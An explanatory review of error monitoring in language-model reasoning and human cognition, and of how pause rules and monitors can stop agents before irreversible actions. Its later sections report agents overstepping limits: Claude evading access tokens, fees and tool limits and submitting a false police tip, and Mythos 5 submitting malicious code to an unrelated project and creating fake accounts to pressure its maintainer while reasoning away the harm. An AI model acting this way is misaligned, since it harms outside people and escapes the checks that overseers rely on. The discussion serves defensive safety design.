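Training made the markers better at separating errors from correct steps, but the model also became more likely to write them when nothing was wrong. If one step in 20 contained an error, the trained model would write "wait" after about 37 errors and 241 correct steps in every 1,000 steps, so only 13 percent of its warnings would follow an error.

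The improvement was much smaller or absent when reinforcement learning followed training on worked examples of reasoning. d' rose from 0.82 to 1.02 in a 7B model and fell from 0.97 to 0.86 in a 32B model. A designer who wants to use "wait" as a signal therefore has to measure its hits and false alarms on the exact model version in use.

It is harder to establish whether the model changes anything after writing the word. A language model used as a judge estimated that the share of markers followed by a revision fell from 51 to 42 percent during training, but this judge was unreliable. When human experts labelled 60 sentences, their estimate of the share that revised something rose from 1.3 percent at the start to 15.9 percent late in training, while the judge's estimate for the same sentences fell from 26.0 to 12.9 percent. The human sample was small, but it does not support the claim that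 revision became rarer.

Much of the checking in reasoning traces confirms what the model has already decided. Kou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kang and colleagues, *First Try Matters*, which found this pattern in reflections that follow a first answer. Hwang and colleagues distinguish uses of "wait" that come before the right answer suddenly becomes much more probable from those that come after. The earlier ones tend to reopen the reasoning, while the later ones tend to recheck an answer the model has already reached. This fits Scalena and colleagues' finding that rechecking after the commitment boundary rarely changed the answer.

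If many of these checks are redundant, blocking the words should save tokens with little loss of accuracy. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, tried this by making 17 words, including "wait", "but" and "check", almost impossible for a model to choose. They tested three models trained with reinforcement learning on three sets of competition mathematics problems. The reasoning became 13 to 31 percent shorter, and changes in accuracy ranged from −2.7 to +6.0 percentage points.

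The models could still check their work with the words blocked. In one example, Qwen3-32B checked its solution once by substituting it into both original equations, whereas the unrestricted version went through essentially the same algebra five times. QwQ-32B's accuracy on the 2025 AIME competition rose slightly, from 66.7 to 68.0 percent, when Wang and colleagues blocked only the words, but fell to 40.0 percent when a prompt told the model to skip its reasoning.

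Removing the words is not a safe default, because some models depended on them more. Smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model, lost more than 12 percentage points on the same competition. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, a model that works with images, lost 7.25 points on one difficult benchmark while its reasoning became 60 percent shorter.

Kou and colleagues tested a more selective rule in four models, blocking the markers only after steps where low entropy suggests confidence, but it did not meet the criteria they had set in advance. They also inserted "Wait," after correct steps. According to the automated judge, OLMo-3 at the end of training then revised the step in 20.8 percent of continuations, compared with 5.5 percent after "Next,". The judge agreed poorly with people on this task too, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Tsui found large benefits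 from adding "Wait" after an error, but a program that adds it everywhere may also lead the model to revise correct steps.

A model doesn't need to write "wait" to reason well, and what it does during a pause matters more than whether it writes that word. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 10.8 to 91.4 percent, though the prompt format partly explains the low starting score. The trained model wrote "wait" four times in almost 2.4 million tokens.

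### Returning to the first faulty step

A program can make a model choose a step in its reasoning and start again from there, instead of relying on the model to revise the right part. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) call their version of this Thought-ICS. They took inspiration from research on the ACC, although that research mostly concerns single responses rather than long chains of reasoning.

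1. The model writes its solution in separate steps, each containing one observation, calculation or deduction.
2. A check decides whether the final answer is right. If it is, the process ends.
3. If not, the model rereads the numbered steps and names the first faulty one.
4. The program deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from what remains.
5. The process repeats, up to a fixed number of rounds.

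In one example, Qwen-32B had to find the distance between two parallel lines. It chose an unsuitable method in step 3 and reached a wrong answer. When asked to find its mistake, it named step 4, so its next attempt kept the unsuitable method and failed again. It then named step 3, chose another method and found the right distance, 7.

Keeping a faulty step often ruins the next attempt. A new attempt was 2.7 times as likely to succeed when the steps it kept contained no error, as determined from the judgements of three Claude models. Part of this difference may arise because errors in easy problems are easier to find and fix. Models also located errors more easily when the text was divided into separate steps. Between 36 and 90 percent of their choices then left an error-free beginning, compared with 17 to 67 percent when they had to quote the faulty passage from continuous text.

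Samanta and colleagues tested eight models on 540 problems in mathematics, science and common sense. When they used an answer key to tell the models which answers were wrong, accuracy rose by 15 to 31 percentage points. Their published scores imply that the models corrected between 32 and 53 percent of their initial wrong answers.

Some of that gain comes from having several tries. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random and is told after each wrong guess that it is wrong will soon reach the right answer. LLaMA-8B's accuracy rose from 21 to 67 percent on difficult multiple-choice science questions, but from 9 to 25 percent on AIME, where the model had to produce a number. The comparison with continuous text is fairer because both methods used the answer key. In that comparison, Thought-ICS corrected 34 percent more of the wrong answers.

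Without an answer key, the models had to judge their own answers. Each model wrote questions about its solution, answered them one by one without seeing the solution, and compared the results. It also carried its criticisms into the next attempt. The two GPT-OSS models gained 15.9 and 22.2 percentage points, while the other six models changed by between −0.4 and +3.9 points. The GPT-OSS models wrote their solutions with their usual separate reasoning turned off, so some of their gain may come from thinking at greater length during the checks.

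A majority vote did better than self-correction for those six models. Taking the most common of ten answers raised their accuracy by 4 to 15 points, although these figures come from a different set of runs. Qwen-32B gained 5.6 points from voting and 3.7 from self-correction, and each method used around 5,000 extra tokens. GPT-OSS-120B gained only 5 points from voting and much more from self-correction.

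Models that judge their own answers can also change right answers to wrong ones. With a simpler check that showed the model its whole solution, self-correction fixed 10.8 percent of the answers that were wrong at first and made 3.9 percent of the right ones wrong. If those rates stayed the same, self-correction would lower accuracy for any agent that was initially right more than about 73 percent of the time. At 90 percent accuracy, it would fix about 11 answers in every 1,000 and make 35 others wrong. The models also became worse at recognising right answers in later rounds, so designers should limit the number of rounds.

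GPT-OSS-120B used an average of 10,871 extra tokens per problem, of which 10,179 went to deciding whether the answer was right and only 295 to rewriting it. Replacing the model's self-assessment with a quick outside test, such as running the code, could therefore save most of this computation and avoid many of the mistaken revisions.

### Changing an answer before writing it

The models described so far have to undo a choice that is already in the text. Some experimental models do part of their reasoning before they write anything, by passing their activations through the same layers many times. Cui and Ye (2026) studied one of these, the 3.5-billion-parameter Huginn-0125, in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*. After each pass, researchers can read the answer the model would give if it stopped there.

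They gave the model 260 questions with four options each and followed its leading answer over 30 passes. They counted a change as backtracking if one answer led for at least three passes in a row, then later a different answer did the same and became the final one. This happened in 32 percent of cases. For example, when asked how biologists classify starfish, the model first favoured "fish", then changed to "echinoderm".

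In 72 percent of these changes, the abandoned answer was a tempting one, the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. By chance, this would happen at most a third of the time. The pattern resembles how the flanker network recovers from a wrong response.

Accuracy was 34 percent higher in cases with backtracking, but this is only a correlation. Questions with one tempting wrong option may give the model more opportunity to recover than questions it doesn't understand. Only 52 percent of the changes ended at the right answer, so a change doesn't prove that the model corrected a mistake. To find out whether the extra passes help, researchers would have to compare the model's answers with and without them on the same questions.

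### Handing over to a stronger model

If a model lacks the skill to repair its own reasoning, a larger one can take over for a few steps. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TrigReason*, describe a system in which a model with 1.5 billion parameters does most of the work and a model with 32 billion steps in under three conditions:

- **At the start:** The larger model writes the first 20 steps, because small models often choose a poor plan.
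- **After excessive confidence:** It rewrites a step if the small model gave more than 85 percent of the tokens a probability above about 95 percent.
- **After repeated hesitation:** It writes the next step if the small model used words such as "wait" or "maybe" in three steps in a row.

On the 2024 AIME problems, having a larger model step in after repeated hesitation raised accuracy from 23.3 to 29.6 percent, even though it did so on fewer than 5 percent of steps. Letting the larger model continue for two or three steps added little. A run of hesitations may be a better reason to pause than a single "wait", which models often write after correct steps.

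Unlike a conflict signal, the confidence trigger fires when there is almost no competition between tokens. It could catch the confident errors that entropy misses, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Zhao and colleagues report that 94.6 percent of traces with a clear error contained a step with excessive confidence, while only 38.1 percent of all steps were excessively confident. The first figure is a share of traces and the second is a share of steps, so they can't be compared directly. If each step independently had a 38.1 percent chance of excessive confidence, about 99 percent of ten-step traces would contain at least one such step.

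Accuracy fell from 29.6 to 26.3 percent when this trigger was set to fire less often. But the larger model then wrote fewer steps, which could explain the fall by itself. A fair test would give the larger model the same number of steps as the trigger does, but choose them at random.

With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the combined system was about as accurate as the larger model alone. The larger model was more accurate when it had more tokens, so handover mainly saves computation. In a trial with the small model on a local computer and a larger one on a remote server, the combined system was 2.5 percentage points less accurate than the larger model alone. It was 44 percent faster and 73 percent cheaper than an earlier system that used the larger model to score every step.

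Scoring every step took a lot of compute and was unreliable. QwQ-32B rejected 56.8 percent of the small model's steps, but it also rejected 53.4 percent of the steps in its own reasoning. A stronger model may therefore be more useful for redoing doubtful steps than for approving or rejecting every step. It still can't supply a fact that neither model has, such as whether somebody needs the records in `data_old`.

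### Repairing the error or asking the user

Suppose the agent has written a setting that deletes log files after 30 days, and a check suggests the number is wrong. If the user asked for 90 days in the instructions, the agent can correct its mistake by rereading them. If nobody has written down the right number, the agent can only guess or ask.

Let k be the chance that the agent has the information it needs. In this invented example, a repair takes 10 seconds and succeeds 90 percent of the time if the agent has the information, or 10 percent if it has to guess. Its overall chance of success, s, is therefore 0.9k + 0.1(1 − k). Asking takes 60 seconds of the user's time, and the user gives the right number 95 percent of the time. If L is the loss in seconds from leaving a wrong number in place, the expected losses are

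repair = 10 + (1 − s)L

ask = 60 + 0.05L

The table shows how likely the agent must be to have the information before repairing is better than asking.

| Loss from a wrong setting | Repair if k is above |
|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 44% |
| 200 seconds | 75% |
| 600 seconds | 96% |
| 1,500 seconds | Never |

An agent should therefore repair small slips itself and ask the user about serious errors, even when it probably has the answer. If an error would lose 1,500 seconds, asking a user who is only slightly more reliable than the agent's best repair still saves more time on average than the interruption takes.

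The agent's confidence is a poor guide to k. Kumaran and colleagues found that even a probe of Gemma's activations predicted only slightly better than chance which revisions would succeed. A program can instead require the agent to point to the line in the instructions or files that supports the new number. If the agent can't find one, k is low. The program can also run fresh attempts. If they produce several different numbers, the model is probably guessing, though attempts that agree could still share a mistake.

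If the user is away, the agent can stop and leave the old logs alone. That is the best choice when the expected harm from another guess is greater than the harm from using the extra disk space.

Trying a repair first is easier to justify when an outside test can check the result. Suppose the error is a bug in some code, and a quick test shows reliably whether the repair has worked. The agent then needs to ask only if the repair fails, so the expected loss is 10 + (1 − s)(60 + 0.05L), where s is the chance that the repair works. If L is 600 seconds, the agent should try a repair before asking whenever s is above about 11 percent.

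## Pausing before actions that cannot be undone

A failed code repair does little harm because the agent can run the test and try again. Deleting the only copy of some records can't be undone, so the agent has to pause before the command runs. Psychologists have found that people can hold back a movement they have begun to prepare until about a fifth of a second before it starts. The program that carries out an agent's commands can hold a command for hours, so the hard part for the agent is recognising which ones to hold.

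### A race between going and stopping

In the stop-signal task, people press a button as fast as they can when a go signal appears, but on a minority of trials a stop signal follows and they must try not to press. Hendrick, Ide and colleagues (2010), in *Dissociable Processes of Cognitive Control during Error and Non-Error Conflicts*, gave the task to 60 adults. A dot turned into a circle, which meant "press", and on a quarter of trials an X then replaced the circle, which meant "stop". Each successful stop lengthened the delay before the next X by 64 milliseconds, which made stopping harder, and each failure shortened it by the same amount. Participants stopped on 50.6 percent of stop trials.

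In 1984, Logan and Cowan explained performance on this task as a race. A go process starts at the go signal and ends in a press, while a stop process starts at the stop signal and ends in holding back. *Towards Dependent Race Models for the Stop-Signal Paradigm* represents the two durations as independent random variables, T_go and T_stop. The person presses if

T_go < delay + T_stop

A successful stop leaves no movement to time, so researchers estimate how long stopping takes from failed stops. *Towards Conceptual Clarification of Proactive Inhibitory Control* illustrates the method. The numbers here are invented.

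1. The stop signal comes 250 milliseconds after the go signal, and the person fails to stop on 40 percent of trials.
2. On trials without a stop signal, the fastest 40 percent of presses take less than 450 milliseconds.
3. If the go process runs the same way on both kinds of trial, those fast presses are the ones that escape. The stop process must therefore finish at about 450 milliseconds.
4. It started at 250 milliseconds, so stopping took 200.

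Hendrick and colleagues estimated that stopping took 205 milliseconds on average, while an ordinary press took a median of 568. The next table extends the invented example to other delays, assuming that press times are normally distributed with a mean of 480 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 120.

| Delay before the stop signal | Stop process finishes | Presses that escape |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 250 ms | 3% |
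| 150 ms | 350 ms | 14% |
| 250 ms | 450 ms | 40% |
| 350 ms | 550 ms | 72% |

A person can no longer stop a press due at 450 milliseconds once 250 milliseconds have passed, even though the finger has not yet moved. In the model, a stronger desire to stop makes no difference unless it changes the speed of the process that produces the press or the process that stops it.

The estimate depends on the assumption in step 3 that a possible stop signal leaves the go process unchanged. *Visual salience of the stop signal affects the neuronal dynamics* describes the usual way to check this. Presses on failed stop trials should be faster than ordinary presses, because only fast ones escape being stopped. Every session in that study passed this check for at least one kind of stop signal, typically the easier one to see.

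The task can also help test whether the ACC triggers an increase in control. Hendrick and colleagues found that people with more ACC activity during successful stops showed a larger rise in prefrontal activity when they stopped again soon after another stop trial. However, several other regions showed the same relationship, and a further analysis found no sign that the ACC relayed their signals. For failed stops, the strongest links were with the thalamus and insula. Like the studies of brain damage, these results suggest that people can adjust without depending on a single conflict monitor.

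### Whether people pause first and cancel second

Someone reaching for a light switch may freeze for an instant at a loud bang and then carry on. Some researchers think deliberate stopping begins in the same way. *Examining motor evidence for the pause-then-cancel model of action-stopping* (Tatz, Carlson and colleagues, 2024) describes a proposal in which a fast pause broadly suppresses movement after any striking event, whether or not it calls for a stop. A slower cancel process then suppresses only the action the person no longer wants. The main sign of the pause is that, shortly after a stop signal, the brain's motor output becomes less excitable even for muscles that have no part in the task.

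In the proposal, the pause comes from a short pathway through the subthalamic nucleus, the structure that holds back every response in Frank's network. *Cortical Contributions to Attentional Orienting and Response Cancellation in Action Stopping* attributes the cancel process to a different pathway, which probably starts in the pre-supplementary motor area, a region that helps prepare movements.

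Activity in the subthalamic nucleus fits the two steps, according to *A cortico-subthalamic circuit rapidly engages and releases inhibition of specific movements*. Any striking signal while people prepared a movement automatically restored inhibition. The inhibition lifted again when they had to stop one movement and continue another, but it rose above its normal level and stayed there when they had to stop everything.

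Muscle recordings are harder to reconcile with a second step. *Global Motor System Suppression as the Primary Mechanism of Human Action Stopping* measured individual trials and found that activity in the responding muscle ended before the estimated stopping time, while the broad suppression was still under way. That leaves very little time for a separate cancel process to contribute. *Has stopping stopped making sense?*, a review of the dispute, agrees that muscle evidence mostly points to one mechanism, though it notes a study that may have separated two under specific conditions. Tatz and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have found few if any signs of the cancel process in the motor system. The evidence is therefore better for a quick, broad suppression than for a separate cancel stage.

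A designer can use the two-step arrangement before the dispute is settled. Suppose the agent has queued commands to run the tests, delete `data_old` and email the user a summary. If a warning arrives, the program can hold all three at once without judging which is dangerous. It can then release the tests while it examines the deletion, and keep holding the email because the summary would say that the directory is gone.

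### What changes when software can wait

If a program checks each command before running it, there is no race between the action and the signal to stop, because the command can't start until the check has finished. There is a race if the monitor runs alongside the agent. Suppose the monitor takes three seconds to assess a command, and a deletion begins after one second and removes 500 files a second. By the time the monitor can stop it, 1,000 files are gone. A monitor that reads transcripts at the end of the day is too late to stop the deletion, though it can help prevent the next accident.

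Pausing can also cause harm. An agent that pauses halfway through moving a database from one disk to another may leave both copies unusable. The pause should come before the first step of such a sequence, when the program can still hold back all of the steps.

Deciding what counts as irreversible is harder, because it depends on the surroundings as much as on the command. The command that deletes `data_old` is the same string of text whether or not a backup exists. A user can usually reverse a change to a file under version control, and a shop may refund a payment, but nobody can make a recipient forget an email. A designer can sometimes avoid the question by changing the action. The agent could move `data_old` to another disk and delete it after 30 days. (Moving it to a recycling folder on the same disk would be safe too, but wouldn't free the space that the tests need.)

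A reversible action can also go beyond what the user asked for. Reading a file in a colleague's private folder changes nothing on the disk, yet the user may never have meant to allow it. A list of destructive commands won't catch such an action, so the agent has to compare it with the request.

Newer models are more careful in this kind of work but still need a check. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the technical report for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports tests of destructive behaviour in coding sessions. When the evaluators supplied the opening of the model's output, Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18 to 25 percent of cases, compared with 40 to 48 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

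### Agents that did not stop

In 2026, several agents went beyond their tasks on the live internet. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases from the company's own testing and use of Claude, mostly ones in which the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Claude reached data that a website had placed behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. In other cases, it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form it should not have. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that the form was an invented tip to the police. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

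The token, the fee and the tool's limits were each a kind of stop signal, and the agent encountered them before it acted, so it had time to stop. It apparently treated the restriction as another obstacle to getting the result, like a missing software package. Both a missing package and a restriction can produce an error message, so an agent that has learned to persist through errors needs some way to tell them apart.

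In a more serious case in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access, its usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off, and in nine of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) states that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

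The set-up made stopping less likely. Cyber Daily reports that a configuration mistake had left the tasks without an apparent solution, which pushed the models toward more transgressive methods. The testers had also not told the models to avoid deceiving people, because they did not think models with alignment training needed that instruction. An agent could stay within its limits only by giving up. Designers can make stopping easier by providing an explicit way for the agent to report that it can't finish the task, and by not scoring that report as a failure.

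### Knowing that an action is harmful

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried to find out what would have made the model stop. To a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the malicious code, they added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Then they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

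After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but with 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. A question could therefore bring out the warning, but the model did not use it while working on the task. Five other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, also frequently attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would do harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of the gap in three models.

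Adding an explicit instruction worked much better than giving facts alone. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs, down from every run. With only 25 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent. Even 3 percent is too high for an instruction to be the only protection against irreversible actions.

The models' reasoning suggests that warnings failed in more than one way. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the attacking runs contained any reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, no warning appeared, although the model could often have produced one if asked. In other runs, the model raised the possibility of harm and then argued it away. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that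 the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file.

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and counted them in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. If a model were simply bad at weighing evidence, some of its mistakes should have supported the conclusion that the maintainer was real. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and think a drive to complete the task probably causes it, though they had no access to the training process that might confirm this. In Anthropic's assessment of separate incidents, Mythos 5 also continued after edits made it clearer that the setting was real, though it acknowledged a greater chance of harm. In some of those incidents,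 models did try to stop the task.

Before a consequential command, the program could ask the model in a separate run whether the target is real and whether it is within the task, and block the command if either answer is no. This check would have worked in the runs with many added facts. It would probably have failed in the original situation, because Mythos 5 needed about four added facts before it usually gave the right answer. The model also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated the longer it worked on the task. The program should therefore ask early, or ask a copy of the model that has seen the request and the proposed command but not the hours of work that led to it.

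### Stopping for the wrong reason

An agent may hold back without having recognised a reason to. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated security challenges, each with a stated target, and recorded how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone other than that target. They also looked at the main reason each model gave in its reasoning when it did not go ahead.

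| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

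Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it saw or expected obstacles, such as difficulty creating an account. It might attack more often where that is easier. The low rates of the newer Claude models are hard to interpret because they more often suspected that the challenge was a test of their conduct. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, so its rate may not carry over to real systems either.

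When a model did attempt a delivery, its mistake was choosing the wrong target, not executing the delivery badly. Checking only whether a command will work would not catch this mistake.

### Asking a person without asking too often

By the formula, asking the user is the better choice when an error would be serious and the agent lacks the facts to judge. This assumes that the user reads the request, which becomes less likely as the number of requests grows. The following figures are invented to illustrate how much this matters.

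An agent might run 200 commands a day, two of them dangerous. If it asks the user about every command and the user reads one request in ten, the user catches 10 percent of the dangerous commands. If it asks only about ten listed commands, and the list includes 80 percent of the dangerous ones, the user might read nine requests in ten and would then catch 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent. Asking about every command catches more only if the user reads more than 72 percent of the 200 daily requests.

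The race model still applies to the user here, though no longer to the program. Someone used to approving requests may click within half a second of seeing one, too soon for reading to stop the click. Keeping the approval button inactive for a few seconds blocks these early clicks, but it doesn't make anybody read, so the wording still matters. "Allow this command?" gives the user nothing to base a decision on. A useful request includes the directory's name, a list of what the agent found there, whether a backup exists and what the user would lose.

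The agent should also ask once about a whole plan where it can. A user who has agreed to delete three named directories doesn't need to be asked again about each one, provided the program holds any other deletion.

### A fixed list or a signal

A fixed rule pauses every action of a listed type, such as deletions, payments and changes to access permissions, however confident the agent is. A signal-driven rule pauses an action when a measurement crosses a threshold, for instance when a classifier flags the agent as exceeding its task.

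Fixed rules fail when an agent finds a route the designer did not list, as Claude did when it used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its fetching tool. A rule that pauses the standard delete command would miss a build tool's clean-up script that removes the same directory. It would also interrupt the user when the agent harmlessly deletes files it created a minute earlier. Basing the rule on a command's effect instead of its wording reduces both problems. For example, the operating system can deny the agent's account permission to delete files it did not create, whichever command it uses. After its own incident, AISI similarly argued that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

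A signal to pause can fail if it relies on the agent's own account of its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues discuss an earlier incident at Anthropic in which Mythos 5's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified, and a monitor that reviewed transcripts afterwards would probably not have flagged them. A signal based on the agent's actions is harder to explain away. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gains access to the internet. The classifier blocks the action before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

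Ending the task is a strong response to an alarm that will sometimes be false. According to the notes on Mythos Preview, Anthropic's monitoring found that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of its outputs, or fewer than 100 in a million. If a classifier caught all of those and wrongly flagged one harmless output in 1,000, at least ten out of eleven alarms would be false. That may be acceptable in a laboratory's security tests, but in ordinary coding work an alarm should only hold the command for a second check while the rest of the task continues.

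The two kinds of rule work better together than alone, but they should not have equal power. Since the invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found all favoured going ahead, a signal that depends on the agent's reasoning should only add pauses, never remove them. Even if the agent becomes confident that `data_old` holds only leftovers, the program should block the deletion until a backup exists or the user approves it. After fifty approvals, the user can take the familiar build directory off the list, but the agent should not be able to.

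## Testing whether a pause rule works

A pause rule that looks sensible can still interrupt harmless commands, miss harmful ones, or pause an agent that then runs the command anyway. A designer can check for these problems by testing the rule in four steps.

1. Define the errors that matter. "The agent makes a mistake" is too vague to count. "The agent deletes a file that the user still needs and cannot restore" is something a person can check.
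2. Record the signal without acting on it. The agent works on copies of real projects, and the program logs the signal before each command and then runs the command. If the rule were already pausing the agent, the designer would not see which commands would have done harm.
3. Set the threshold on separate data. The designer chooses the signal and its threshold on one set of projects and scores them on another.
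4. Turn the rule on and measure outcomes as well as warnings. Outcomes include lost files, useful commands that the rule blocked, right choices that the agent reversed during a pause, and the user's time.

The designer needs separate data because a useless signal can look good by luck. Suppose the designer tries 20 unrelated, useless signals on 1,000 commands, ten of them harmful. With so few harmful commands, each signal's AUROC typically differs by about 0.09 from the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the best of the 20 will score about 0.67.

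Ten harmful commands are also too few to measure a hit rate. If a rule catches nine of them, its true hit rate could plausibly be from 56 percent to nearly 100. If it catches 90 of 100, the range narrows to between 82 and 95 percent. A designer will usually have to measure hits on extra, staged harmful cases and false alarms on ordinary work, then combine the two using the real frequency of harm. Staged errors may make the rule look better than it is, since Tsui found that models recognised inserted errors much more often than errors that models had made and missed.

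### What the AUROC leaves out

When errors are rare, even a rule with a high AUROC can give mostly false alarms. If p is the share of actions that are harmful, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, the share of pauses that are warranted is

pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

The table applies this formula to a rule with a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent in three kinds of work.

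| Harmful actions in 1,000 | True warnings | False warnings | Pauses that are warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 10 | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |

The AUROC is the same in every row, about 0.98 if the signal's values follow two normal curves of equal width. That matches the best published probes. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.98 for probes that detect mistakes in a model's calls to outside tools. If 10 actions in 1,000 are harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9 percent, with no loss of hits, for half of the pauses to be warranted.

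The AUROC also averages over false-alarm rates that are too high to use in practice. Suppose signal A gives half of the harmful actions a higher value than any harmless one, but cannot distinguish the other half from harmless actions. Signal B spreads the harmful actions evenly across the top half of the harmless range. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. If the designer allows false alarms on 1 percent of harmless actions, signal A catches about half of the harmful ones and signal B catches 2 percent. A designer should therefore report the hit rate at the false-alarm rate the agent will run at.

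### What to compare the rule with

Suppose a harmful action loses 1,000 units, a pause uses 10 units, and pausing before a harmful action prevents it 60 percent of the time. The table compares the same rule with four alternatives over 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful. The last row assumes that rereading the instructions at the start would prevent three of the ten.

| What the agent does | Harmful actions that go through | Units spent | Total loss |
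|---|---|---|---|
| Never pauses | 10 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Pauses before every action | 4 | 10,000 | 14,000 |
| Pauses 59 times at random | 9.6 | 590 | 10,240 |
| Pauses on the 59 warnings | 4.6 | 590 | 5,190 |
| Spends 590 units on rereading its instructions | 7 | 590 | 7,590 |

An agent that never pauses shows how much harm there is to prevent. Comparing the rule with random pauses shows whether the signal that triggers a pause matters, because any check will prevent some harm if the agent runs it often enough. Comparing the rule with another use of the same computation shows whether pausing is a good use of it. In a real test, that other use might be a majority vote over several attempts, or a larger model.

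Pausing before every action is a poor choice here because it uses 9,410 more units than the rule and lets through only 0.6 fewer harmful actions. It becomes the better choice once a harmful action loses more than about 15,700 units. For irreversible deletions, a signal may have to work better than always pausing, which is much harder than working better than no rule.

### Reliable effects and unreliable scores

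The Stroop and flanker effects replicate well but rank individuals poorly, and Hedge and colleagues trace this to two meanings of "reliable". An experimenter calls an effect reliable if nearly every study finds it, which is easiest when everybody shows about the same effect. A researcher who wants to rank people needs a score that puts them in the same order each time, which is possible only if they differ. The usual measure is

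reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

On the Stroop task, the extra time students took to respond to conflicting words had a reliability of 0.60 in one group and 0.66 in another. These figures are somewhat higher than those for the flanker task but below 0.8, the level researchers usually call excellent.

A measure can have low reliability because people differ little on it, even when measurement error is small. In the first group, the flanker slowdown had a typical error of 15 milliseconds, compared with 24 for plain response times on congruent trials. Yet the plain times ranked students more consistently, with a reliability of 0.74 compared with 0.40 for the slowdown. Leaving aside shifts between sessions, these figures imply that students' true slowdowns varied by only about 12 milliseconds, while their true response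 times varied by about 40. Subtracting one condition from the other removes most of the difference between fast and slow students but leaves much of the noise.

Better tasks can make individual scores more reliable. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes a redesigned flanker task and a combination of the Stroop task with another conflict task that each produced reliable individual scores in fewer than 100 trials.

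Scores for the ERN depend heavily on how many errors a person makes. Ellis, Sijtsma and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability Theory for Measurements with Variable Test Length*, analysed a flanker task in which some people made only a few errors. The reliability of a person's average ERN was between 0.56 and 0.66, depending on the method, and for a single error it was about 0.19. If every error is an equally good measurement with reliability ρ, the average of n errors has a reliability of

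nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.19, reliability is 0.65 for eight errors and 0.92 for 52. In a separate sample, *A dimensional investigation of error-related negativity (ERN) and self-reported psychiatric symptoms* found a reliability of 0.90 when people made an average of about 52 errors. *Updating the relationship of the Ne/ERN to task-related behavior* warns that eight errors, which earlier studies had suggested were enough, are often too few.

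A single ERN reading is weak evidence of whether a particular response was an error. *A network analysis of affective and motivational individual differences and error monitoring* reports an average ERN of −3.7 microvolts, but readings from the same person varied by about 8 microvolts from one error to the next. If those readings are normally distributed, about a third of a typical person's errors would produce a positive reading. Classifiers that combine readings from many electrodes are more accurate, but not accurate enough to run a pause rule. *Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control* reports that classifiers identified error responses with 61 to 68 percent accuracy while people operated a brain–computer interface.

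The same problems affect tests of language models. The benefit of a pause rule is a difference score, accuracy with the rule minus accuracy without it. Suppose a designer measures this benefit for two models whose accuracy is about 80 percent, using a new set of 200 tasks for each accuracy score. The standard error is 2.8 points for each accuracy score, 4.0 points for each benefit, and 5.7 points for the difference between the two benefits. If one model gains five points and the other gains two, the designer has learned almost nothing about which model is better suited to the rule. Using the same tasks in every run reduces the noise.

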